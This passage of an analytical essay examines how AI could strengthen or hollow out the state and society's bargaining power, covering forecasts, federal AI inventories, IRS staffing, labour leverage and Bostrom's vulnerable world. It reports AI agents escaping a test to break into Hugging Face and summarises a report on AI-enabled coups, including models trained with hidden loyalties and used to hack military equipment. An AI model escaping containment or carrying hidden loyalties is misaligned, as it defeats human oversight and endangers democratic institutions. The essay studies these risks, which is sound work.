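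Hammond expects the worst overload between 2032 and 2035. Economic activity outgrows the agencies' ability to track it, AI accountants make tax returns too complicated to audit, and lawsuits written with AI overwhelm the courts. People take their disputes to private AI arbitrators and trust a platform's safety rating more than an inspector's. By the late 2030s the federal government has handed so much to contractors that it is, in his words, "a glorified nexus of competitive contracts". In the 2040s a private laboratory prepares to switch on a superintelligent system, and no public body can stop it.

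This is the default path Hammond describes, in which the government barely adapts, but he thinks a better one is possible. His larger point is that AI could destroy the institutions needed to prevent a catastrophe well before the most dangerous systems exist.

### The predictions for 2024 to 2027

Hammond also made predictions for the period that is now nearly over. They can only receive interim grades, since a year remains.

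| Prediction | Events by December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Most content on the internet is synthetic | Machine-made text and images are common, but no reliable count covers the whole web | Unproven |
| News media and Hollywood lead the fight against AI | The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, and Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in 2025; other publishers sold OpenAI licences | Mostly right |
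| AI automates paperwork, with an effect like the downsizing of the late 1990s | Chatbots spread quickly through large organisations; the deep job cuts in the US government were a political decision | Half right |
| Several weak AI agents leak out and spread malware, like the Morris worm of 1988 | OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, but the known cases were break-ins at particular organisations | Partly right |
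| Governments rush to nationalise computing and telecoms | Governments subsidise chips and restrict their export, but companies still own most of the large AI data centres | Wrong so far |
| Platforms shut out bots, and discussion moves to private channels | Cloudflare, which protects many websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in 2025; tools for proving that a user is human remain marginal | Partly right |

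He also expected science to accelerate and society to feel harder to understand, but he gave no measure for either. His record is respectable for an essay written in September 2023, especially on escaped agents. It is little help in judging whether AI will hollow out the administrative state, though, because agencies hardly appear in these years of the forecast. The one prediction about state power, nationalisation, is the most clearly wrong.

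### Legibility and perfect enforcement

The opposite forecast is that AI will strengthen the state by making society easier to measure. The political scientist James C. Scott called a society "legible" when officials can record and measure it, for example through birth registers or financial reports. Governments can regulate only what they can measure. Bullock and colleagues expect AI to make much more of life legible, since software could analyse camera footage as it arrives, whereas police now look at it after someone reports a crime. Officials could then enforce existing rules more strictly and monitor things they now ignore. In the extreme case, which Bullock and colleagues call "perfect enforcement", every small breach brings a penalty.

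Bullock and colleagues expect a "legibility arms race" in which AI also helps people hide by creating opaque financial structures and false identities. They point out that electronic payments helped to suppress black markets in countries like India, while Bitcoin gave money launderers a new method. Rich taxpayers would probably gain most, since an employee whose company reports her wages can hide little of her income.

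Their example of perfect enforcement is a recall of Tesla cars that rolled through stop signs. The law requires a full stop, but drivers often creep through empty junctions, and police can overlook it. Tesla described the recall in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator.

In October 2020 Tesla added a "rolling stop" to the test version of its Full Self-Driving software. The feature let a car pass an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour if seven conditions held, including that the owner had enabled the feature, the car detected no relevant traffic, cyclists or pedestrians near the junction, and every road there had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. NHTSA met with Tesla on 10 and 19 January 2022. On 20 January Tesla decided to disable the feature in all 53,822 affected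 cars with an over-the-air software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature.

A traffic officer has to see each offence, but here the regulator changed the behaviour of a whole fleet after two meetings, and no driver received a ticket or a hearing. Oxford Law Blogs (2023) describes a scale of automated compliance that runs from warning the driver, through automatic fines, to "impossibility structures" that rule the offence out. For the software, the recall belongs in that last category, though owners can still roll through a junction when driving manually.

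Bullock and colleagues say the software picked up the habit from data on human drivers, but Tesla's filing describes a feature the company designed, with a speed threshold and a setting to turn it on. NHTSA could therefore read a written rule and object to it. If a neural network had absorbed the habit from human driving, the agency would have had no such rule to read and would have needed test drives or fleet data to find the habit. Perfect enforcement may therefore get harder as software relies more on learning, unless regulators can also test what it has learned.

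Whether the recall was a good use of power is debatable. 4brad's *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype*, a post on a blog about self-driving cars, calls it a surprisingly bold exercise of regulatory power and probably a terrible idea. Shay (2015) raises the more general worry that legislators wrote many laws expecting lenient enforcement. A machine that never overlooks a breach makes such a law harsher than they intended. In NHTSA's favour, a flaw in one update is repeated across thousands of cars, so it can endanger far more people than one careless driver.

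Bullock and colleagues hope that strict enforcement will embarrass legislators into fixing outdated laws. Copyright is a discouraging precedent. Bots constantly scan the internet for infringing material and send takedown notices with almost no human involvement, as *AI and Microdirectives* on Schneier on Security notes, yet Congress has kept the basic procedure of the 1998 law behind those notices. Tesla's seven conditions were arguably a better rule for empty junctions than the statute, but nobody in the recall had the job of asking whether the law should change. In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, Guenther criticises the hope behind such systems that AI could give every law one correct answer for every case, and raises the loss of human judgement as a problem for constitutional democracy.

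The recall also counts against a more radical hollowing-out forecast. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) argues that autonomous AI will escape the law in democracies and dictatorships alike, because software is not a legal person and no penalty can deter it. But NHTSA did not need to deter the software because it could deal with Tesla. Veitch's argument is stronger for the AI agents he describes that run on blockchains and control their own money, since a regulator may find no company behind them.

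### Inventories and staff cuts

US agencies must publish lists of how they use AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses in 2025, 69 per cent more than in 2024 and five times the 2023 total. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a rise of 105 per cent for the same year, but it starts from a lower 2024 total of 1,757 uses, while the Brookings percentages imply about 2,130.

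Some of the growth comes from better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that the agency had begun to include research projects it had previously left out. Without NASA, the rise on the Brookings baseline is about 50 per cent. Nearly 60 per cent of the uses with a known status were still pilots or had not started. The lists also omit the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, where the most intrusive tools are likely to be.

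But newer systems probably did spread. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

Meanwhile, 22 large federal agencies lost nearly 256,000 employees between December 2024 and January 2026, more than 11 per cent of their staff (GAO 2026). The Department of Education lost over 45 per cent and the Department of Homeland Security about 1 per cent. E&E News' *Year-end data reveals extent of Trump’s agency purges* (2026) reports a cut of about 16 per cent across the Environmental Protection Agency and the departments of Energy and the Interior.

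These agencies shrank because the Trump administration chose to cut them, partly by paying people to leave, not because AI overwhelmed them. Hammond foresaw weaker agencies but expected American politics to be too gridlocked for large changes to the civil service. He may turn out to be right about the result, but he was wrong about how it would happen.

### The tax agency

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is the best place to check both forecasts, because it has used AI for years and Hammond singled it out. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared the agency's internal lists of AI uses over time and interviewed its officials. The IRS listed 10 uses in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025. These counts exaggerate the growth, because 43 of the uses on the later list had started before the first list appeared, and 61 per cent of the 126 were still in development.

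The IRS's staff shrank over the same period. TIGTA (2026), the Treasury's inspector general for the tax agency, found a net fall of 28 per cent by January 2026. About a third of the revenue agents, who audit financial records, had left, and many of the people building the AI had left too. The IRS research unit told GAO that it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least part of the time, and The Washington Times (2026) reports that the chief technology officer suspended 10 of 11 projects after half of the team left.

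A later audit, summarised in the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*, shows the effects on enforcement. From fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2025, new audits of individuals fell by 30 per cent, audits of people with incomes above $400,000 fell by 27 per cent, and revenue from audits fell by 35 per cent. But revenue from collection work, which pursues unpaid tax and missing returns, was 17 per cent higher in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2023, largely because the IRS had resumed automated notices that it paused during the pandemic.

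So within one agency, automation raised money from people its computers could already identify while skilled auditing declined. This evidence is limited because the notices come from older software rather than modern AI, the figures compare years without a control group, and part of the gain may come from a backlog left by the pause. Hammond expected audits to collapse in the early 2030s because AI would make tax returns too complicated. Audits fell in 2025 because there were fewer auditors, and the agency will also lack those auditors if the complicated returns arrive.

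None of this measures how AI affected tax enforcement or the speed of casework. The federal inventories count uses, not results, and GAO found that over a quarter of the IRS entries did not explain how the agency would benefit. The field evaluation of tax-fraud software that Bullock and colleagues cite is more informative about AI's effects than thousands of inventory entries, and in that case the bottleneck was the department's slow follow-up.

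### Floods of comments

Hammond's image of agencies under something like a denial-of-service attack, in which a flood of requests disables a website, has a well-documented precedent from before modern language models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that a single college student had submitted with automated software.

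The commission repealed the rules anyway, so the flood hurt the public more than the state by making real comments harder to find. Language models make the problem worse because they can word each letter differently, which defeats the simplest way to spot copies. They could also slow regulators down. US agencies generally have to consider comments and answer the significant ones before they issue a rule, and a court can overturn the rule if they don't. A company that wanted to delay a safety rule could generate thousands of plausible technical objections. Police usually don't have to follow a similar procedure when they buy facial recognition software.

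### Stronger police, weaker inspectors

Both forecasts can therefore come true in one country. Brookings found that law enforcement accounted for 54 per cent of the Justice Department's AI uses and 36 per cent of Homeland Security's. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the FBI went from 19 AI uses to 50 in a year. These counts come from incomplete lists and do not show that the FBI solved more crimes. Homeland Security's total staffing barely changed, but its cybersecurity or disaster-relief agencies could have lost staff. Even so, staffing fell far more at Education and the Environmental Protection Agency.

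Politics explains part of the difference, but the work differs too. Much policing means finding a face, a number plate or a name in a mass of data, which AI does well, and the target is usually an individual with few means of hiding. A safety inspector has to understand a company's factory or software, often against the wishes of a company that has better engineers and its own AI. AI can therefore make it easier for the state to monitor individuals while making companies harder to inspect.

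Much of the state's new strength also depends on outside suppliers. Brookings found that contractors built or helped build 72 per cent of the fully deployed uses for which agencies reported the builder. This fits Hammond's expectation that public capacity would become derivative of private capacity, even in agencies that are gaining power. Veitch quotes a Palantir executive who said in 2021 that the company aimed to become "the US government's central operating system".

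Outsiders learn little about the riskiest tools. Agencies are supposed to publish details of testing, monitoring and appeals for "high-impact" uses, those where AI is the main basis for a decision. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of this information. Between 2024 and 2025 agencies also moved 32 uses out of the high-risk category, including nine law-enforcement tools at the Justice Department.

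Acemoglu and Robinson's diagram gives the state a single score, which hides the split between policing and safety regulation just as it hid the one between crushing crowds and collecting taxes. Suppose the state in the formal model's simulated country scores 0.9 at policing and 0.1 at safety regulation, while society stands at 0.4. The state's average is 0.5, so the country looks nearly balanced, and the model predicts that both sides will grow to full strength. But if society's real contest is with the police, the gap is 0.5, and society's incentive to invest is about half what the average implies. It invests 0.077, less than the 0.1 it loses to decay, and shrinks until it gives up. The average also hides a regulator too weak to stop a dangerous model.

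The example exaggerates by having society fight on only one front. A better diagram would give each function of the state its own position, so a country could be inside the corridor for taxation and outside it for policing. This would make the theory less tidy, since a change in AI policy might move a country in two directions at once. Society's power would also need more than one score, because a company that dislikes a safety rule can hire lawyers and sue, while a person whom the police misidentify using face-matching software may never learn that software was involved.

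## Can society stay strong enough if AI replaces human labour?

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that ordinary people can build power if they organise. Much of that power has come from governments and employers depending on people to work, pay taxes, fight and carry out orders. People could bargain by threatening to stop. If governments and employers can depend on AI instead, a country might keep its elections, courts and unions while the threat behind them weakens.

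### Where the leverage came from

Belgium's parliament rejected universal male suffrage in April 1893. Workers began a general strike, and within a week parliament had given all men over 25 the vote, with extra votes for some. A strike like this works only if nobody else can do the strikers' jobs. When American air traffic controllers struck in 1981, President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them and kept planes flying with supervisors, military controllers and staff who had stayed at work. AI could fill in for strikers in many more jobs. Even if it did the work less well, it would only have to cover for them until they gave in, so strikes could lose their force well before unemployment rose.

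Taxes gave people another source of power over their rulers. Charles I governed England without Parliament for eleven years, then recalled it in 1640 because he needed money for a war against the Scots. Today more than four-fifths of US federal revenue comes from individual income taxes and payroll taxes. If AI companies earned most of the country's income, the government would have to bargain with them instead of with workers.

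Oil states are the nearest existing comparison, and researchers disagree about whether oil wealth weakens democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found in 2011 that oil wealth did not generally make them more autocratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one. But Norwegians still go to work and pay taxes, so we can't learn from Norway what happens when a government needs neither their work nor their taxes.

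Military service has also helped people win rights. Britain gave nearly all men over 21 the vote in 1918, partly because politicians found it hard to refuse men who had fought. Autonomous weapons could weaken this source of power by letting states fight with far fewer people. People may be able to keep their rights without it, since the United States ended conscription in 1973 without taking away anyone's vote. But Americans could still bargain with their labour and taxes, and AI could weaken all three sources of power at once.

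Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders. In March 1920 the leaders of the Kapp Putsch occupied Berlin with troops, but civil servants would not work for them, the central bank would not give them money, and a general strike shut down the city. The putsch collapsed after four days. In Moscow in August 1991 a coup failed after an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. An AI system that released payments or flew armed drones would refuse only if its developers had trained it to.

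### A slow loss of bargaining power

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argued that European elites shared wealth and extended the vote because they feared riots and strikes, which threatened their safety and stopped their factories. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho adds that elites also needed healthy, educated workers, which gave them a reason to support public schools and hospitals.

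He thinks AI could end this dependence, which earlier machines did not. When machines took over physical work, people moved into jobs that required more thought. If AI takes over the thinking and robots take over the remaining physical work, displaced workers may have no other jobs to move into. A country's output and military strength would no longer depend on its population, and the rich would have no material reason to pay for schools, pensions or a universal basic income. Income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed support. The government would then have to make a deal with the AI companies, which would gain a say in public spending.

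Protest would become harder too. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and co-authors, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after unrest and that the purchases helped to suppress it.

Carvalho calls this a "tail risk", an unlikely but extreme outcome. The risk would be smaller if advanced AI were cheap and widely available, because then no small group of companies could control it. But the owners of capital could still manage without workers.

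The argument is weaker on how people would lose the vote than on why elites gave it to them. A jobless majority that still had the vote could elect a government that taxed AI companies and shared the money. Carvalho answers that the companies would spend heavily on lobbying, political donations and persuasion. He also concedes that citizens might have to rely on divisions within the elite, which may be more common than his worst case assumes.

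*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a similar decline that could happen without any elite seeking it. The paper distinguishes two ways people keep large systems working for them. One is deliberate action, such as voting, boycotting companies or striking. The other works because the systems need people. For example, the economy supplies coffee because people earn wages and spend some of them on coffee. About 60 per cent of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy.

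Part of the pressure to automate comes from competition, as in Critch's scenario of automated managers. Regulation adds to it, because employers must follow minimum-wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions for human workers but face few equivalent costs for AI. As companies automate, they grow richer and can influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose control without anyone planning it.

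They also expect that people could grow richer for a time while their influence declined. In a simplified model they present, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. Workers would therefore be best placed to demand protection while their pay was rising, when they had the least reason to strike.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption needs defending, because if people lost their wages, the economy might struggle to finance new data centres. An economic crash could give people time to respond, though it would also hurt them.

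Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Carvalho offers partial remedies, some of which would give citizens power that does not depend on their labour. He proposes choosing some legislators and minor officials by lot, as ancient Athens did. People chosen this way would have less expertise, but he expects AI to make human expertise matter less in government. He also wants competition authorities to measure how much of the economy one person controls, as well as each company's market share. In his example, someone who holds 51 per cent stakes through three layers of companies controls firms worth $300 billion but is entitled to only about 30 per cent of their cash flow. Both reforms would have to pass while citizens still had enough power to demand them.

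### A sudden seizure

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, examines how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. Today a coup needs people to carry it out, and their reluctance to follow unlawful orders is an important check on power.

Forethought expects AI to weaken that check. An army might deploy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no rule for what to do when the two conflict. The head of an AI company could use automated researchers to give new models a hidden loyalty, which those models could pass on to later ones, including models that the armed forces buy. A few people might also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to hack military equipment or design weapons. Coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, so a conspirator might not need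 to control the whole army.

All this depends on AI far more capable than today's. Forethought assumes systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as cyber attack, weapons development and strategic planning, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. It says many researchers and industry leaders find this plausible within five or ten years, though others disagree.

A country with full employment could still be at risk of a coup if its army relied on AI, because a coup would not require automating the wider economy. Job statistics are therefore a poor guide to this danger. Wider automation would matter more after a coup. A general strike helped to end the Kapp Putsch, but a ruler who could replace the strikers with AI would have less to fear from one.

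Forethought recommends buying military AI from several suppliers, ensuring that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup, and testing models for hidden loyalties. It wants legislatures as well as the executive to have technical experts. It also wants AI systems to follow the law, which could make them more reliable than human soldiers, who have often obeyed unlawful orders. But a commander may insist that an order is legal. An AI system that could overrule the commander might prevent a coup, but an army may not trust such a system in a war.

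### Acemoglu's doubts about automation

Acemoglu also does not think liberal democracy could last if 50, 60 or 70 per cent of people became jobless and felt dispensable, as he said in an interview that Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*. He disagrees with Carvalho mainly about how likely such joblessness is.

In *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, Acemoglu argues that liberal democracy did well when it delivered shared prosperity, democratic government and the free pursuit of knowledge. In Dizikes's summary of his account, shared prosperity ended as computers replaced many clerical and factory workers who had earned middle-class wages without a degree, while the new jobs went mostly to graduates. Acemoglu also blames political choices. Lucky's review quotes his charge that an educated elite abandoned liberalism's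 commitments to self-government, community and shared prosperity. If Acemoglu is right, automation can damage democracy long before it makes most people unemployable.

Acemoglu has long expected AI to automate less than its developers claim. In *Power and Progress* (2023), he and Simon Johnson thought AI would lower many people's wages but not cause mass joblessness. His 2024 productivity forecast assumed that within ten years AI would take over only about 5 per cent of tasks, measured by economic value.

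Acemoglu now gives AI more credit. He told Lichtenberg that anyone who still called it a "stochastic parrot", a machine that strings together plausible words without understanding, must have their head in the sand. He also praised its progress in coding and mathematics, but said the models still needed "a lot of detailed babysitting". He saw little evidence of wide adoption outside coding, and noted that employment in customer service had barely changed.

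The evidence from 2026 supports part of this. Census figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August show that the share of US firms using AI rose gradually, from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Song Yang found that even in coding, AI raised activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

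The evidence on young workers is less reassuring. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement, so Acemoglu may be right about the labour market as a whole. But if employers mainly stop hiring beginners, the damage could take years to show up in total employment, and fewer young people would enter the workplaces where unions recruit.

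None of these figures measures bargaining power directly. A better test would be whether employers can keep operating for longer during a strike than they could a few years ago. Some workers still have leverage. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI.

Acemoglu's remedies would keep people needed. He wants "pro-worker AI", tools that make workers more effective instead of replacing them. He would also reconsider how taxes treat capital gains and wages, limit the dominance of large technology companies and give workers more say. He values unions partly because they let people practise governing themselves, which he considers almost unimaginable under an authoritarian government. But his plan depends on companies or governments choosing tools that may cost more than full automation, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to put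 those that do so at a disadvantage.

### Can AI make citizens stronger?

The political economist Andy Hall argues in *Building Political Superintelligence* that AI could strengthen society because it will make intelligence cheap, as the printing press did with information. A citizen could have an AI assistant that followed the city council, reported what her representative had done since the last election, claimed benefits she was owed and commented on proposed rules. Companies and lobbies already pay people to do much of this, so cheaper help for citizens could reduce their advantage.

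His supporting evidence comes mostly from older technology. James Snyder and David Strömberg found that where newspapers covered American politicians more closely, voters knew more about them, voted less along party lines, and had representatives who worked harder. AI might have similar effects, but the study doesn't show that it will.

Hall's own experiments mostly show what could go wrong. He asked a group of AI agents with different goals to govern themselves. Their constitution grew from fewer than 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they got almost nothing of substance done. In another experiment, AI recommendations on shareholder votes matched those of professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording could reverse the AI's advice. His team also found that agents given repetitive, grinding work changed the political views they expressed. In Japan, AI models recommended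 the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because they could access the party's website but few established newspapers.

Hall treats these as design problems and proposes testing agents where mistakes would do little harm, such as school board meetings. Testing is a reasonable response to unstable views and unreliable advice, but it would not change who owns the agents. An AI company can change the agent that represents a citizen, and the agent might not properly pursue a complaint against that company. Hall wants agents to have something like a lawyer's duty to a client, with technical safeguards that would reveal a breach. He thinks the hardest task is writing rules that bind the companies, because they often have little incentive to limit their own power.

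An agent of this kind also gives people knowledge but no leverage. It can show a citizen that an agency broke the law, but someone still has to make the agency stop. Making it easier to organise might help. For example, civic platforms could show officials where a divided public agrees, and agents could find thousands of tenants with the same complaint and help them sue, though the tenants would still need a court that the government obeys.

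### How the corridor could close

The formal model of the Red Queen race contains no term for work. Society's strength counts fully however little anyone needs its labour. One simple way to include labour is to multiply society's strength, x, by a number k, the share of it that still counts when governments and employers can manage without people. The state then wins if

s ≥ kx + σ

Society's gain from one more unit of strength becomes k × h(s − kx), because each unit counts for less and the two sides are less evenly matched. With the costs from the earlier simulation, this gain must be at least 0.65 for society to keep replacing the strength it loses to decay. The table starts with both sides at full strength. The values of k are invented, since nobody has measured it.

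| Share of society's strength that counts (k) | Society's gain from maintaining it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Society stays at full strength |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | Society stays at full strength |
| 0.75 | 0.64 | Society declines to zero |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Society declines to zero |

Society stays at full strength if it loses a fifth of its leverage, but if it loses a quarter (k = 0.75), it eventually loses its power. Its strength falls by only 0.0015 per unit of time at first, but eight times as fast once it has dropped to 0.9. This can happen without any change in the law, because people stop organising when it no longer gets them enough.

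In this version of the model, Hall's proposal would lower society's cost of building strength. If society kept only half its leverage, that cost would have to fall by well over half for society to stay at full strength. If leverage (k) fell to zero, even free organising would not help, because nothing society did could affect the outcome. Better tools for citizens can therefore make up for a partial loss of leverage but not a total one.

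The model leaves out votes and court orders, which could still give people power after their labour had lost its value. These work only if whoever runs the payments, the police and the army obeys them. Officials and soldiers have sometimes obeyed the law against a ruler's wishes. In a highly automated state, whether AI systems did the same would depend on how developers had trained them and who could change them.

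## Does preventing catastrophe demand more state power than the corridor allows?

People who are losing leverage over their government have good reason to want a weak one. But a weak government may be unable to stop an AI catastrophe, and preventing some dangers might require more power than any government has today. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains how such dangers could arise.

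Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks that only luck has kept them from drawing a black one. It is hard to prove that luck was responsible. He cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war, but he notes that scholars such as Kenneth Waltz think the risk was always low.

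### Easy nuclear weapons

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough.

If nuclear weapons could have been made from common materials such as glass and batteries, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. A government could have closed the physics departments, but some of the expelled students would have worked out the reason. Even in an optimistic scenario, police would have been confiscating glass and batteries and raiding homes after a few cities had been destroyed.

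The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn contains a ball like this. If technology keeps developing, at some point it will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
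- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

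### Four vulnerabilities and two remedies

| Type | How the devastation happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person or a small group can cause it | Easy nuclear weapons |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to cause it | Nuclear weapons that make it safe to strike first |
| 2b | Very many people each do a little damage | Much worse global warming |
| 0 | Nobody intends it, and the danger is hidden | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

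AI could fit several rows. A model that let anyone design a pandemic virus would create a Type 1 vulnerability. Bostrom gives a race to build superintelligent AI as a possible Type 2a case, because a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to a more reckless rival.

He considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. Stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, though it can make sense to slow the most dangerous lines of research. Changing people's motives would not help much against Type 1, since a single person might be enough to cause catastrophe. He suggests that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

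This leaves policing that stops attacks before they happen, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. Policing addresses Type 1 but does little about Type 2a, because a government that can watch all its citizens still has a reason to race its rivals. Bostrom adds that strong control at home may have made wars worse, since the bloodiest ones depended on states that could tax, conscript and spread propaganda effectively.

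### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what extreme preventive policing might look like, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones upload encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The Orwellian names are deliberate. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces, and both AI and people watch the officers for abuse.

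Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output. That comes to a little over $1 trillion for the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, which was below 1 per cent of output only after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. At market exchange rates, it was about 1.2 per cent. Either way, money would not be the main obstacle, and Bostrom thinks the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

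He considers building a surveillance system in advance and keeping it mostly switched off, because such a system would take years to build, while a blogger could publish a recipe for mass destruction with only hours or days of warning.

He admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later government could use the existing system to impose totalitarian rule. He suggests reducing the risk with "structured transparency", which requires several independent parties to agree before the system operates and shows each official only the information she needs. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. It might, but a frightened government might just as easily expand the careful system, because it would already have the cameras and the staff.

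### What Bostrom's critics got wrong and right

Bostrom says his paper offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments for and against surveillance. He claims only a pro tanto reason for it, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. But *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, at one point calls his plan a "one-size-fits-all antidote". After a commenter quoted the paper in reply, the essay's author conceded that the wording was sloppy, but noted that other passages do describe the argument as pro tanto.

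The correction is fair, but the paper's presentation makes the misreading easy. The box of policy implications on its first page says that a general defence against Type 1 inventions would need worldwide real-time surveillance, sometimes before the invention exists. The box mentions cheaper partial measures but not the risk of totalitarianism. Futurism, a technology news site, reported that Bostrom "suggests we lean into mass government surveillance", though it also quoted his warnings about the risks.

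*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, another post on the forum, raises a more serious problem. Surveillance that protects people from one catastrophe could make another more likely, a totalitarian government that nobody can ever remove. The post rightly expresses low confidence in this critique, since nobody can yet estimate either risk well. Many people would accept less privacy to prevent mass death, but the choice is much harder if both options risk permanent disaster.

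### How much power, and who controls it

Bostrom asks how much state capacity survival requires, while Acemoglu and Robinson ask what keeps that capacity from becoming despotic. A Shackled Leviathan with enough capacity would satisfy both. Bostrom requires extreme reliability only against acts that nearly everyone opposes, so the state could still be bad at catching shoplifters. But he also says his hypothesis does not require the power to prevent devastation to be legitimate, so one dominant superpower could impose prevention on everyone else.

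Acemoglu and Robinson's theory suggests that his safeguards are incomplete because someone also has to watch the independent parties, just as someone had to watch Gilgamesh's rival Enkidu. In their account this depends on an organised public, but people who wear microphones cannot plan a strike without the government hearing them. Acemoglu (2024), in a foreword for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, counts AI-enabled surveillance in China, Russia and Iran among the dangers to democracy, but he thinks people could develop the technology in less repressive ways.

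### A minimum for safety on the corridor diagram

The following argument combines the two theories in a way that none of these authors does, and its numbers are invented. The corridor diagram plots state capacity on the vertical axis and the power of society on the horizontal axis, so the minimum state capacity needed to prevent a catastrophe is a horizontal line. The corridor slopes upward to the right, so a high line crosses it only where society is also strong.

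The need for a minimum level of state power to prevent catastrophe adds a third danger to the two that Bullock and colleagues describe, because a country can be free and well balanced but still unable to protect itself. If its society is weak, it can build the state up to that minimum at once and risk despotism, or it can strengthen society first and risk a catastrophe in the meantime.

The earlier simulation of the Red Queen race gives a rough idea of how long that takes. Once society is above its threshold of 0.35, it keeps growing as long as the state is no more than about 0.40 ahead. A society at 0.2 keeps growing only if the state's lead is no more than about 0.30.

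Suppose society's power starts at 0.3. The government keeps state power equal to society's power while society's power grows, then raises state power to the minimum in one step and holds it there.

| Minimum state capacity for safety | Weakest society that keeps growing after the step | Time society needs to get there from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.26 | None |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 5.6 |

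If the minimum state power is 0.6, the government can act immediately. At 0.8, it has to wait 1.9 units of time. If it acts immediately anyway, the state leads society by 0.5, and society weakens until it gives up. A government with the cheap monitoring from the earlier example might not wait. If state and society both start at 0.3, such a state reaches 0.8 by itself in about 1.6 units of time. Society has reached only 0.34 by then, and it begins to decline.

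Waiting for society is also risky. If a state below the minimum faces a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in each unit of time, waiting adds about an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe when the minimum is 0.8, and nearly 45 per cent when it is 1. Whether this risk is worth accepting depends largely on whether a country can recover from despotism. It cannot in the short-sighted version of the model. Chile recovered after 17 years, but its dictatorship had no AI to watch the opposition.

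These figures are only as reliable as the model, whose units of time do not correspond to years. The model also gives the state a single score, which does not distinguish inspecting companies from policing people. Knowing where every large AI data centre is gives a government capacity that safety requires but hardly any power over ordinary people.

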